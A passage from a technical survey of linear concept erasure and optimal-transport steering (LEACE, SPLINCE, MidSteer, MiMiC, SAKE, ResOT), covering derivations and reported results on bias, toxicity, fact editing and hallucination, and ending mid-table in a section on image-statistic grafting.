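r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(-1/2) (x − μ).

With k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. If Σ has no inverse, the method uses a pseudoinverse instead, which leaves directions with no variance unchanged.

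For two classes, a short argument shows why this edit is the cheapest. Let δ be the difference in means and write the edit as r(x) = x − M(x − μ). Erasure requires Mδ = δ. The cost is the sum over coordinates j of the variance of m_j·x, where m_j is row j of M, and the requirement on that row is m_j·δ = δ_j. Each row thus poses the same small problem, which is to find the linear score with the least variance given its inner product with δ. For an inner product of 1, the solution is

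w = Σ^(-1)δ / (δ·Σ^(-1)δ),

and row j is δ_j w. The edit becomes

r(x) = x − δ (w·(x − μ)).

Every point moves parallel to the difference in means, by an amount that depends on a linear score with weight vector w. This vector points in the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two classes.

Because each row can be optimised separately, giving some coordinates more weight when measuring the size of the edit does not change which edit is optimal. *LEACE* proves that the same edit is smallest under every squared norm that comes from an inner product, which covers any fixed reweighting of directions. This partly settles the earlier worry that Euclidean distance may not reflect what the network is sensitive to, although a sensitivity that varies from point to point might lead to a different edit.

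### Why an oblique projection moves points less

Earlier erasure methods used orthogonal projections, because an orthogonal projection sends each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. But guardedness determines only which directions the edit must collapse, not the subspace where the points land. LEACE uses this freedom to choose a projection that is generally oblique, meaning that points do not move perpendicular to the subspace they land in.

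In an example from *LEACE*, x1 and the label z are independent and take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and x2 = x1 + z. Only x2 covaries with the label. The orthogonal projection sets x2 to 0, which moves points by an average squared distance of E[x2²] = 2. LEACE replaces x2 with x1, which reduces this distance to E[z²] = 1. Both edits remove the label, but the projection also removes the copy of x1 in x2, which LEACE restores from the first coordinate.

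### When each input's label is known

LEACE has to work from x alone. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the LEACE work, describes a version for users who know every input's label in *Least-squares concept erasure with oracle concept labels* (2023). It shifts each class to the common mean:

x′ = x − (μ_i − μ) for an input of class i.

The previous section proved that shifting a class is the smallest edit that gives it a chosen mean, and μ is the point with the smallest average squared distance from the class means. Therefore, no edit of any kind can equalise the means with a smaller average squared change than shifting each class so that its mean is μ.

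In this example, two equally common classes have means 2 apart, and each class has variance 1 in every direction. The costs below are averages over all the data.

| Edit | Movement | Transport cost | Variance left in each class along δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Every point loses its coordinate along δ | 2 | 0 |
| Label-aware version | Each class moves 1 towards the other | 1 | 1 |
| One class onto the other | Half the points move 2 | 2 | 1 |

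LEACE's mean squared displacement is the whole variance along δ, of which 1 lies within the classes and 1 comes from the gap between their means. This equals the displacement from moving one class onto the other only because the means are 2 apart. For means s apart, the mean squared displacement is 1 + s²/4 for LEACE, s²/4 for moving both classes to the midpoint, and s²/2 for moving one class onto the other. LEACE is therefore a smaller edit than moving one class only when s is above 2.

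If the classes have the same shape, shifting one onto the other is an optimal transport map between them. The label-aware version consists of two transport maps, one from each class to a distribution halfway between them (their Wasserstein barycentre, which a later section covers). LEACE applies the same function to both classes, which flattens them along δ but doesn't turn either into the other, so it is not a transport map between them.

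LEACE may not reach its own output distribution with the smallest possible mean squared change to the data. Suppose the pooled data are Gaussian and B is not symmetric. By Brenier's theorem, a different affine map then produces the same output distribution with a smaller mean squared change. That map can't erase the label, because LEACE is the smallest affine edit that does. The two maps send individual points to different places, and erasure depends on where each point goes as well as on the overall output distribution.

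The label-aware version can add information about the label to the data. For example, if a coordinate takes only whole-number values and the edit shifts the two classes by 0.15 in opposite directions, the fractional part reveals the label perfectly. EleutherAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on data edited with the label-aware version often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE cannot add information about the label because its output depends only on x.

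### The experiments of 2023

In the original tests on biographies, logistic regression could no longer recover gender after LEACE, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The other experiments erased part-of-speech information to study whether language models rely on it.

Belrose and colleagues labelled English text with 18 parts of speech, erased the label from one layer of the language model BERT at a time, and measured how well the model still filled in missing words. They compared LEACE with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out the direction it uses. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. With LEACE, accuracy changed little up to layer 8 and dropped most at layer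 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, so an experimenter using only INLP would have located the model's use of parts of speech there instead.

They then erased part-of-speech information from every layer in turn, fitting each edit to the activations produced by the previous edits. They call this concept scrubbing. They compared it with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the same directions by orthogonal projection, and with a control that erased random subspaces of equal dimension. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

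| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models. Both methods guarantee guardedness at each layer, so this is fairly direct evidence that the smaller edit helped, although SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean. In early runs, LEACE made the activations of some models grow until the computation failed, which the researchers fixed by blending in some of the orthogonal projection.

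The evidence about parts of speech is weaker. A predictor that uses only token frequencies scores 2.66 on the Pythia data, and three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse, so scrubbing probably removed more than part-of-speech information from them. The random control is also a weak comparison, because a random 17-dimensional subspace usually holds little of the variance, so erasing it changes the activations much less.

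### Preserving the task or switching the concept

LEACE's minimal edit has no advantage over other projections that collapse the same directions if someone then refits a linear classifier without regularisation. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that all such projections then lead to the same predictions. An invertible linear map connects any two of them, so the new classifier can undo the difference. The choice of projection matters when the later weights stay frozen, as in a language model, or when the refitting is regularised.

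For these cases they propose SPLINCE, which minimises the same cost as LEACE under one more constraint. The covariance between the representation and a task label y must stay exactly as it was:

BΣxz = 0 and BΣxy = Σxy.

The constraints conflict if the erasure must collapse a direction that covaries with the task. Otherwise, SPLINCE has a closed form similar to LEACE's. It moves the representation at least as far as LEACE does, because it chooses from a smaller set of edits.

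Holstege and colleagues tested it on the last layer of three Llama models, with prompts about professions. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They erased the stereotype score and measured how much a one-unit rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" against "she". A factor of 1 means no effect. All three methods cut the stereotype factor from 3.6–4.0 to 0.79–0.88. The factual factor, which an ideal edit would leave unchanged, varied widely.

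| Model | No edit | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

LEACE again preserved more than SAL. SPLINCE kept the factual factor highest despite making larger edits, so when the task is known, specifying what to protect can matter more than keeping edits small. But in both Llama 2 models, SPLINCE amplified the factor well above its original value instead of preserving it. The researchers also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers.

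The same covariance can serve to replace a concept. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, first show that a common steering recipe, projecting out the normalised difference in means, is LEACE for data with mean zero and identity covariance. Their own method, MidSteer, takes two concepts with indicators z1 and z2 and finds the smallest affine edit for which Cov(r(x), z1) = Cov(x, z2). Writing c1 and c2 for the covariances of x with the two indicators, the solution for a single pair is

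r(x) = x + (c2 − c1)(w·(x − μ)), with w = Σ^(-1)c1 / (c1·Σ^(-1)c1).

Setting c2 = 0 gives LEACE. Setting c2 = −c1 gives a reflection called LEACE-Switch, which swaps a concept with its absence. Matching covariances moves the source mean onto the target mean only if the two concepts are equally common in the data, because c1 = p1(μ1 − μ) and c2 = p2(μ2 − μ).

Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer and LEACE-Switch to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, and the two methods worked about equally well. When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, LEACE-Switch turned it into a horse, and the motorcycle score fell from 70.7 to 53.3, while MidSteer left it at 70.7. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text from Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.346, with helpfulness unchanged.

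That toxicity result used a strength of 5, but the minimality theorem applies at strength 1. In steering images from violence to peace, also at strength 5, MidSteer removed the most violence but changed the images most. Its Fréchet inception distance, which is the squared Wasserstein distance between Gaussians fitted to image features, was 134.6, compared with about 122 for the two alternatives. These results support MidSteer's one-way target more than they support minimal movement.

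### Leakage within task classes

Erasing an attribute over the whole population can leave it visible among inputs with the same task label. In the earlier biographies example, 80% of the men and 20% of the women are engineers, and the rest are nurses. If a linear score averages 1 for engineers and 0 for nurses, regardless of gender, then men average 0.8 and women 0.2. Guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. If the gap between professions is to stay at 1 for both genders, the edit must make women score 0.6 higher on average than men in the same profession, a difference that wasn't there before.

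He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this conditional leakage. They prove that when the task and the attribute are associated, a representation that linearly guards the attribute must either have equal means for the two task classes or have means that differ by attribute within at least one of them. SPLINCE keeps the task means apart by design, so it also has conditional leakage.

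They measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. They report AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. With embeddings from the medical model RAD-DINO, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best attack still predicted tube status with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870.

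Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the attribute's means within each task class and leaves the overall means free to differ. It needs no labels once fitted. The score for predicting the diagnosis recovered to 0.865, and the score for the attack within diagnoses stayed at 0.767. But the benefit depends on a strong association between the attribute and the task. Most associations were weak across 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and the planned test did not find a significantly smaller task loss after correction for multiple comparisons.

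The X-ray data also support the warning about label-aware edits. He and colleagues tried a published method that, like the label-aware version, regresses the embeddings on the sensitive attribute and subtracts the fitted part. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, a small neural network then detected the tube better from the edited embeddings than from the unedited ones, by 0.066 to 0.142 in AUROC across three encoders.

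### What nonlinear attackers recover

He and colleagues applied LEACE to CelebA embeddings from four vision models, then trained attackers on the edited embeddings. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as the theorem guarantees. On new images, linear attackers scored 0.538 to 0.554, because class means estimated from a sample differ slightly from the true means. A small neural network scored 0.863 to 0.903. When attackers were also given the task label, they retained between 91.5% and 97.3% of their original advantage over chance after LEACE.

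For a binary attribute, LEACE removes one of the 768 dimensions in these embeddings, and a nonlinear attacker can use any class differences that remain in the others. Nonlinear models with legitimate uses also benefit from the information left behind. On the X-rays, a small network's AUROC for the diagnosis fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical edit can block every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

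Anyone who releases embeddings should therefore assume that a determined recipient can recover the attribute. The figures are weaker evidence about edits inside a running model. Its later layers are also nonlinear, but their weights are fixed and have not been trained to find the information that remains after the edit.

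## Matching means and covariances to reduce bias and toxicity (MiMiC)

Erasure suits a user who wants a model to ignore an attribute, but it is a doubtful way to stop a model from writing insults. Singh and colleagues point out that a language model whose representations no longer separate toxic from non-toxic text may lose the ability to tell the two apart, and could then write toxic text more often than before. The user wants toxic representations to become non-toxic ones, and non-toxic ones to stay as they are. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the single function that LEACE applies to every input with a function that has two branches:

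s(x) = Wx + b if x belongs to the source class, and s(x) = x if it belongs to the target class.

They derived two edits of this form, both optimal for the reasons given earlier. The first matches the means by adding the difference in means, which other researchers were already using as a steering vector. The second also matches the covariances, using the Gaussian transport map, which they named MiMiC.

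Their proof ends with the remark that the constraints alone determine the second map, so minimising the movement makes no difference. This is a slip, because the rotated maps described earlier satisfy the same constraints with more movement. The slip matters because the experiments don't test whether minimal movement helps. None of them compares the Gaussian map with another map that matches the covariance, so they can only show whether closer matching helps.

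The procedure has six steps:

1. Run labelled texts from both classes through the model and store one representation per text.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of each class.
3. Compute the matrix A of the Gaussian map, or set A to the identity to match only the means.
4. Decide which class a new representation x belongs to.
5. If it belongs to the source class, replace it with A(x − μs) + μt. Otherwise leave it alone.
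6. Pass the result to whatever comes next, such as a classifier or the model's output layer.

### Deciding which representations to move

The theory assumes that the class of each input is known, but in practice it has to be predicted. For the fairness experiments, Singh and colleagues trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the class from the representation. It identified gender in biographies with 96.8% accuracy on held-out data, so the method treats about 3% of biographies as the wrong gender.

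For text generation they moved a representation if it was closer to the source mean than to the target mean. Expanding the two squared distances turns this rule into

(x − m)·(μt − μs) < 0, where m is the midpoint between the means.

So the rule is a linear classifier that ignores the covariances. Singh and colleagues report, without giving figures, that it controlled generation better than trained classifiers did.

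Both deciders introduce a jump at the boundary between the classes. Suppose the representation is a single number, the source mean is 0 and the target mean is 2. The boundary is then at 1, and mean matching sends 0.9 to 2.9 but leaves 1.1 unchanged, so two nearly identical inputs end up 1.8 apart and in reversed order. An optimal map on the line never reverses the order, so the edit as a whole is not an optimal transport map of the pooled data, although each branch is optimal for its own class. The moments are also guaranteed to match exactly only if the decider makes no mistakes.

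### Bias by neighbours

When classes have equal means, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, but the classes can still form separate clusters. Gonen and Goldberg observed this in 2019 in word representations that other researchers had already altered to reduce gender bias. Words with the same gender association were still neighbours, an effect Gonen and Goldberg called "bias by neighbours".

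Singh and colleagues define an average version of it. Let x and x′ be independent draws from the source class after steering, and y an independent draw from the target class. The expected bias by neighbours is

| E‖x − x′‖² − E‖x − y‖² |,

the gap between the average squared distance within the source class and the average squared distance across the classes. For independent draws, the first term is 2 tr Σs and the second is ‖μs − μt‖² + tr Σs + tr Σt, where the moments are those after steering. Matching the means therefore leaves a gap of |tr Σs − tr Σt|. Matching the covariances as well removes it, whatever the shape of the distributions.

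This is a weak property, because the gap depends on the covariances only through their traces, so shifting the source and rescaling it uniformly would also close it. The gap is also an average over all pairs of points, whereas neighbours are the closest pairs. In the earlier example, one group has its mass at −1 and 1, and the other has half its mass at 0 and a quarter at each of −√2 and √2. The means and variances agree and the expected bias is zero, but every point's nearest neighbours belong to its own group.

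Local neighbourhoods therefore need to be measured separately. For each of 1,000 biographies, Singh and colleagues counted how many of the 128 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity shared its gender. After covariance matching, about 52% did, close to the roughly 50% expected of random neighbours. Mean matching left more clustering. On real data, the Gaussian map reduced local clustering by gender more than the theorem guarantees.

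### Predicting professions from biographies

The main fairness experiment used Bios, a set of short online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Singh and colleagues represented each biography by a single last-layer vector from BERT, GPT-2 or Llama 2 7B, and reduced the Llama vectors to 768 dimensions. They moved the representations of men towards those of women and then trained a logistic regression to predict the profession.

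The measure of bias is the gap in true positive rates between men and women. For surgeons, this is the share of male surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons minus the same share for female surgeons. The root mean square of the 28 gaps, one for each profession, gives a single score, which is zero if the classifier recognises men and women equally well in every profession.

| Model | Edit | Gender gap | Accuracy |
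|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0.155 | 0.799 |
| BERT | LEACE | 0.137 | 0.797 |
| BERT | Means matched | 0.141 | 0.797 |
| BERT | Means and covariances matched | 0.093 | 0.785 |
| GPT-2 | None | 0.168 | 0.676 |
| GPT-2 | LEACE | 0.093 | 0.670 |
| GPT-2 | Means matched | 0.094 | 0.670 |
| GPT-2 | Means and covariances matched | 0.070 | 0.660 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.143 | 0.786 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.133 | 0.795 |
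| Llama 2 7B | Means matched | 0.139 | 0.797 |
| Llama 2 7B | Means and covariances matched | 0.085 | 0.783 |

LEACE and mean matching perform almost identically, as expected, since both equalise the class means. Covariance matching gives the smallest gap for all three models and lowers accuracy by between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points. It accounts for most of the improvement for BERT and Llama 2, while for GPT-2 most of the improvement comes from matching the means. A post-processing method by Xian and colleagues, which a later section covers, had larger gaps and lower accuracy on the two models where it ran successfully.

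Covariances probably matter to a linear classifier because its true positive rate depends on how many scores pass a threshold, and so on the spread of the scores as well as their average. If two groups have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, then 2.3% of the first group and 9.1% of the second score above 2. The variance of a linear score v·x is v·Σv, where Σ is the covariance of x, so matching the groups' covariances equalises the spread of every linear score. MiMiC matches them for men and women overall, not within each profession, which may be why a gap of 0.07 to 0.09 remains.

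### Dialect and sentiment

In a second experiment, matching covariances as well as means did not improve on matching means alone. Singh and colleagues used representations from Llama 2 7B to classify the sentiment of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English as positive or negative. They kept both dialects and both sentiments equally common, but varied the share of African-American English tweets that were positive from 50% to 95%. They then moved the representations of the Standard American English tweets towards those of the African-American English tweets.

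| Positive share of African-American English tweets | Gap: no edit | Gap: means | Gap: means and covariances | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: means | Accuracy: means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.838 |
| 65% | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.866 | 0.812 | 0.804 |
| 80% | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.907 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

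(The table uses the paper's full results, which give higher accuracies than its main text.) Over all ten settings, matching only the means reduced the average gap from 0.116 to 0.034, while matching both means and covariances reduced it to 0.042. Matching only the means gave the smaller gap in seven settings. The two dialects may have had similar covariances, in which case the Gaussian map is close to a plain shift and its extra parameters mostly add estimation error.

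Some of the fall in accuracy is unavoidable, because in the 95% setting a classifier that looks only at dialect is right 95% of the time, and removing the dialect removes that shortcut. But accuracy ends up far below the 0.845 that the classifier reached when dialect was no help. The likely cause is the confounding described earlier for engineers and nurses. In the 95% setting, nearly all the Standard American English tweets are negative and nearly all the others are positive, so an edit that matches the dialects also moves negative tweets towards positive ones.

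### Toxicity in generated text

The toxicity experiment used GPT-2 large. Singh and colleagues fitted both edits to sentences that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic, using the last-layer representation of each sentence's final token. At each step of generation, they applied the edit to the representation used to predict the next token, but only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean.

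They tested the model on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, an online toxicity classifier, and counted any score above 0.5 as toxic. To measure fluency, they used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to compute the perplexity of the continuations, which is higher when text is harder to predict.

| Method | Average score of the most toxic continuation | Probability of toxic output | Perplexity |
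|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 |
| Means matched | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| Means and covariances matched | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.27 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 |

Matching covariances nearly halves the probability of toxic output compared with matching means, but it makes the text less fluent. One steered sample ends by repeating the word "science" three times. The Gaussian map performs about as well as DAPT, which continues training the model on non-toxic text. DExperts, which adjusts each prediction using extra models trained on toxic and non-toxic text, does better on both toxicity and fluency. However, it requires training those extra models, while the affine edits need only two means and two covariances.

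Singh and colleagues also removed the decider and moved every representation, toxic or not. They measured the damage using the edited model's own perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Edit | Applied to | Probability of toxic output | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Means matched | Nearer the toxic mean | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
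| Means matched | Everything | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Means and covariances matched | Nearer the toxic mean | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Means and covariances matched | Everything | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

Applying the Gaussian map to all points reduces toxicity almost to the level of DExperts, but more than doubles perplexity on ordinary articles. The map was fitted to toxic points, so it moves non-toxic points past the target mean, by A(μt − μs) on average, and distorts their covariance, which already matched the target. A shift also overshoots but leaves the covariance unchanged, which may be why it does much less harm.

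These figures weaken the case for covariance matching somewhat. A plain shift applied to every token comes close to the selective Gaussian map on all three measures. Part of the Gaussian map's advantage in the main comparison may therefore come from being a stronger intervention. A fairer test would tune the strength of each edit until both reduced fluency equally.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the edits may fall short of the best methods because the map is fitted to the final tokens of complete sentences, which have the whole sentence as context, but is applied during generation, when most tokens come mid-sentence. If activations at those positions have different means and covariances, the map matches the wrong ones. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by fitting the map to tokens from all positions. They also mention that an affine map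 may be too simple for the task.

### Editing facts with the same map

Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, use the Gaussian map to change what a model states as fact, such as who is the president of the United States. Earlier methods mostly optimise a model for one prompt. ROME, for example, inserts a fact by changing the weights of one layer. Such edits often fail when someone rephrases the question or asks about a consequence of the new fact. SAKE treats the fact as a distribution of prompts instead:

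1. A language model such as GPT-4, or a human expert, writes about 100 paraphrases of the prompt. For questions about consequences, the set also includes prompts such as "The son of the US president is".
2. The source sample consists of the last-layer representations of the final token of these prompts.
3. For the target sample, the same prompts follow an instruction that makes the unedited model give the new answer.
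4. The Gaussian map from source to target becomes the edit.
5. At run time, the system applies the map only if a new prompt lies within a set distance of the centre of the source prompts.

Each fact has its own map, so a user can undo an edit by deleting that map. A larger distance threshold catches more paraphrases but also more unrelated prompts.

A hundred or so prompts cannot determine a covariance matrix in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, so Scialanga and colleagues regularise the estimates in SAKE. Their software adds a constant to the variance in every direction, 0.01 for GPT-2 XL and 0.5 for Llama 2. In directions where neither sample varies, both regularised variances equal this constant, and the map only shifts the activations. In other directions the constant brings the map closer to a pure shift, so SAKE lies between mean matching and covariance matching. With a constant of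 0.5, for example, a direction with source variance 1 and target variance 4 is stretched by √(4.5/1.5), about 1.73, where exact matching would stretch it by 2.

The table shows the percentage of successes over 2,000 edits from the benchmark Counterfact.

| Model | Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.55 | 73.70 | 82.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | Means matched | 85.05 | 35.45 | not reported |
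| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 97.00 | 84.85 | 84.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 99.95 | 68.20 | 93.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | Means matched | 91.05 | 40.73 | not reported |
| Llama 2 7B | SAKE | 97.70 | 82.03 | 85.59 |

When a prompt cast doubt on the new answer, models edited with SAKE still gave that answer in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 1% to 33% for ROME. This follows fairly directly from SAKE's design, because the map acts on the last layer, after the model has processed the objection. On questions that combine the edited fact with another relation of the same subject, covariance matching raised Llama 2's score from 20.79 to 44.32 but GPT-2 XL's only from 47.85 to 50.00.

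Covariance matching helps most on paraphrases, where it roughly doubles the success rate. A likely reason is that the instruction in step 3 makes the model nearly certain of its next word, so the target representations vary little. The Gaussian map reduces the variation among paraphrases to match, while a shift preserves it and leaves some paraphrases too far from the target to produce the new answer. If that is the reason, replacing each representation with the target mean might work as well, even though it is a much cruder edit, because every paraphrase in Counterfact has the same correct answer. Scialanga and colleagues did not try this. They also did not use the pairing in their data, where each prompt appears with and without the instruction. Optimal transport is usually chosen because no such pairing exists, but here an ordinary regression from source to target could have used it.

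### Side effects

Steering can change more than the attribute it targets. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, devised a way to see this in individual sentences. A language model can choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the candidate with the highest total. Their method infers noise that would have produced a given sentence, edits the model, and generates again with the same noise. Any difference between the two sentences is due to the edit, assuming the model's randomness works this way. Other sampling schemes would give other counterfactuals. They tested linear steering, knowledge editing and instruction tuning, and found considerable side effects. For instance, gender edits altered completions that had nothing to do with gender.

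*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) fits MiMiC to male and female biographies in GPT-2 XL. It notes earlier findings that such maps can also change the protagonist's profession. One would expect this error when matching groups whose professions differ. It is evidence against treating MiMiC's output as a true counterfactual, even where the edit narrows the gender gap.

### Tests on newer models

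BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 appeared between 2018 and 2023 and are far behind current systems. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) later tested covariance matching, though on vision-language models from 2023 and 2024. These models describe images and sometimes hallucinate, mentioning objects that are not there. The paper's method, ResOT, compares representations of faithful and hallucinated descriptions of the same images. It finds the main directions of the hallucinated representations, removes whatever they share with the main directions of the faithful ones, and fits the Gaussian map only in the small subspace that is left. With 5,000 pairs of descriptions, the covariances are much easier to estimate in these few dimensions than in the full space.

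ResOT also replaces the yes-or-no decider with a gradual one, which avoids the jump at the boundary. It computes how much better the hallucinated Gaussian fits the current representation than the faithful one does, and converts this to a number between 0 and 1. It then multiplies that number by an overall strength to set what fraction of the way to move the representation.

Originally, 51.4% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained an invented object. Projecting out the subspace reduced this to 37.8%, matching the means within it to 32.0%, and matching the covariances too to 29.2%. Covariance matching also improved caption quality and general performance. But matching the means alone accounts for 19.4 points of the 22.2-point reduction, and the same transport method in a random subspace did not reduce the rate (51.6%), so the choice of subspace mattered more than matching the covariances. Zhao and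 colleagues fit their map to the final tokens of complete descriptions but apply it at every step, as Singh and colleagues did, so a map can evidently work despite this mismatch between fitting and use.

Other recent work has moved away from the full Gaussian map. *DiMaS* (2026) steers robot-control models with a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm, and still uses a binary classifier to decide when to intervene. *AEGIS* (2026) uses a transport distance as a penalty while fine-tuning such models. It keeps only the variance of each coordinate, because full covariances would make training too slow. Speed is less of a concern for steering, which computes the map once and reuses it.

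A further question is whether Euclidean distance is the right cost at the last layer, where MiMiC and SAKE intervene. The next-token probabilities p depend on the last representation only through one known matrix H, which turns it into scores. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that a small move u changes the probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, by about

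½ u·Fu, with F = Hᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)H.

The quantity u·Fu is the variance, under p, of the changes in the tokens' scores. A move that raises every score equally doesn't change the output, but another move of the same length may change it a lot.

The optimal shift stays the same if we replace squared length with u·Fu, where F is a fixed invertible matrix, because Jensen's inequality also holds for this cost. LEACE is also the same under every such cost. The covariance-matching map generally changes, because FA, rather than A itself, must now be symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The choice of distance therefore affects MiMiC's covariance matching but not its mean shift. At the last layer, the model's output matrix can be used to define an alternative to Euclidean distance.

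## Editing image statistics to learn what a network uses

The Gaussian map can also help show which features of the data a network relies on. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues applied it to a classifier's input images instead of its hidden representations. They edited photographs of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, and recorded how the network classified the edited images at each stage of training.

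### The distributional simplicity bias

The experiment tests the distributional simplicity bias, the hypothesis that a network first distinguishes classes by low-order statistics, such as means and covariances, and uses higher-order statistics only later in training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed this hypothesis in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*.

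They derived the order in which a single neuron learns from different statistics when it is trained to separate two classes. Gradient descent first turns the neuron's weight vector towards the difference between the class means. The covariance within the classes then turns it towards Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that LEACE also uses. The next correction depends on fourth-order statistics and would vanish if each class were Gaussian. The boundary between the classes stays a straight line throughout, so the neuron's function doesn't become more complex, although the statistics that determine it do.

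This derivation does not carry over to deep networks, so Refinetti and colleagues ran experiments on them. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks, and trained one network on the photographs and another on Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of each class. For about 50 training steps, the two networks classified real photographs equally well. When the researchers replaced the noise with realistic images from a generative model, the two networks performed equally well for about 2,000 steps. A network that had already trained on a larger set of photographs went through the same stages.

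### How the loss depends on moments

Belrose and colleagues motivate the hypothesis with a Taylor expansion. Let L(x) be the network's loss on an input x, and let μ be the mean input. For an input with a single coordinate, averaging the expansion of L around μ gives

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + ½ L″(μ) E[(x − μ)²] + ⅙ L‴(μ) E[(x − μ)³] + …

The first-order term is missing because the average deviation from the mean is zero. For a whole image, the second-order term contains the variance of every pixel and the covariance of every pair of pixels, and the third-order term contains averages of products of three deviations. If the terms up to second order account for nearly all of the loss, two sets of images with the same mean and covariance have nearly the same average loss, even if they look very different.

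The factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on shrink quickly, so later terms should matter little in an untrained network if its higher derivatives are moderate. Training then adapts the derivatives to the data, which can make the later terms grow. This argument is only suggestive. The number of distinct moments rises exponentially with their order, and the typical moment shrinks fast enough to compensate only if pixels are roughly independent, but neighbouring pixels are correlated. Some common networks also contain kinks, where the expansion does not apply exactly.

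### Why the edit should move images as little as possible

If a network relies only on the mean and covariance of each class, then editing bird images to have the mean and covariance of truck images should make the network classify them as trucks. Belrose and colleagues call this edit grafting.

Many edits achieve the required match, but some make the test useless. Replacing every bird with a randomly chosen photograph of a truck gives the right mean and covariance, but it also changes everything else, so the network's answer would not show which statistics it used. The test needs images that have the low-order statistics of trucks but still show birds. Inserting a rotation between whitening and recolouring, as described earlier, would match the same moments but mix the pixels until no bird was visible. The Gaussian map changes the images as little as the match allows, so the birds are more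 likely to remain visible.

However, squared pixel distance is only a rough measure of what an edit preserves. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, used Gaussian maps to give all classes a common mean and covariance, and the edited photographs became harder to recognise. Belrose and colleagues did not compare the Gaussian map with a map that matches the same moments but moves the images further, so the case for moving the images as little as possible depends here on the argument above.

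### Three edits and their costs

Belrose and colleagues used three edits, each of which changes the images as little as possible while meeting its own requirement. Here d is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10).

| Edit | What it matches to the target class | What it largely preserves | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
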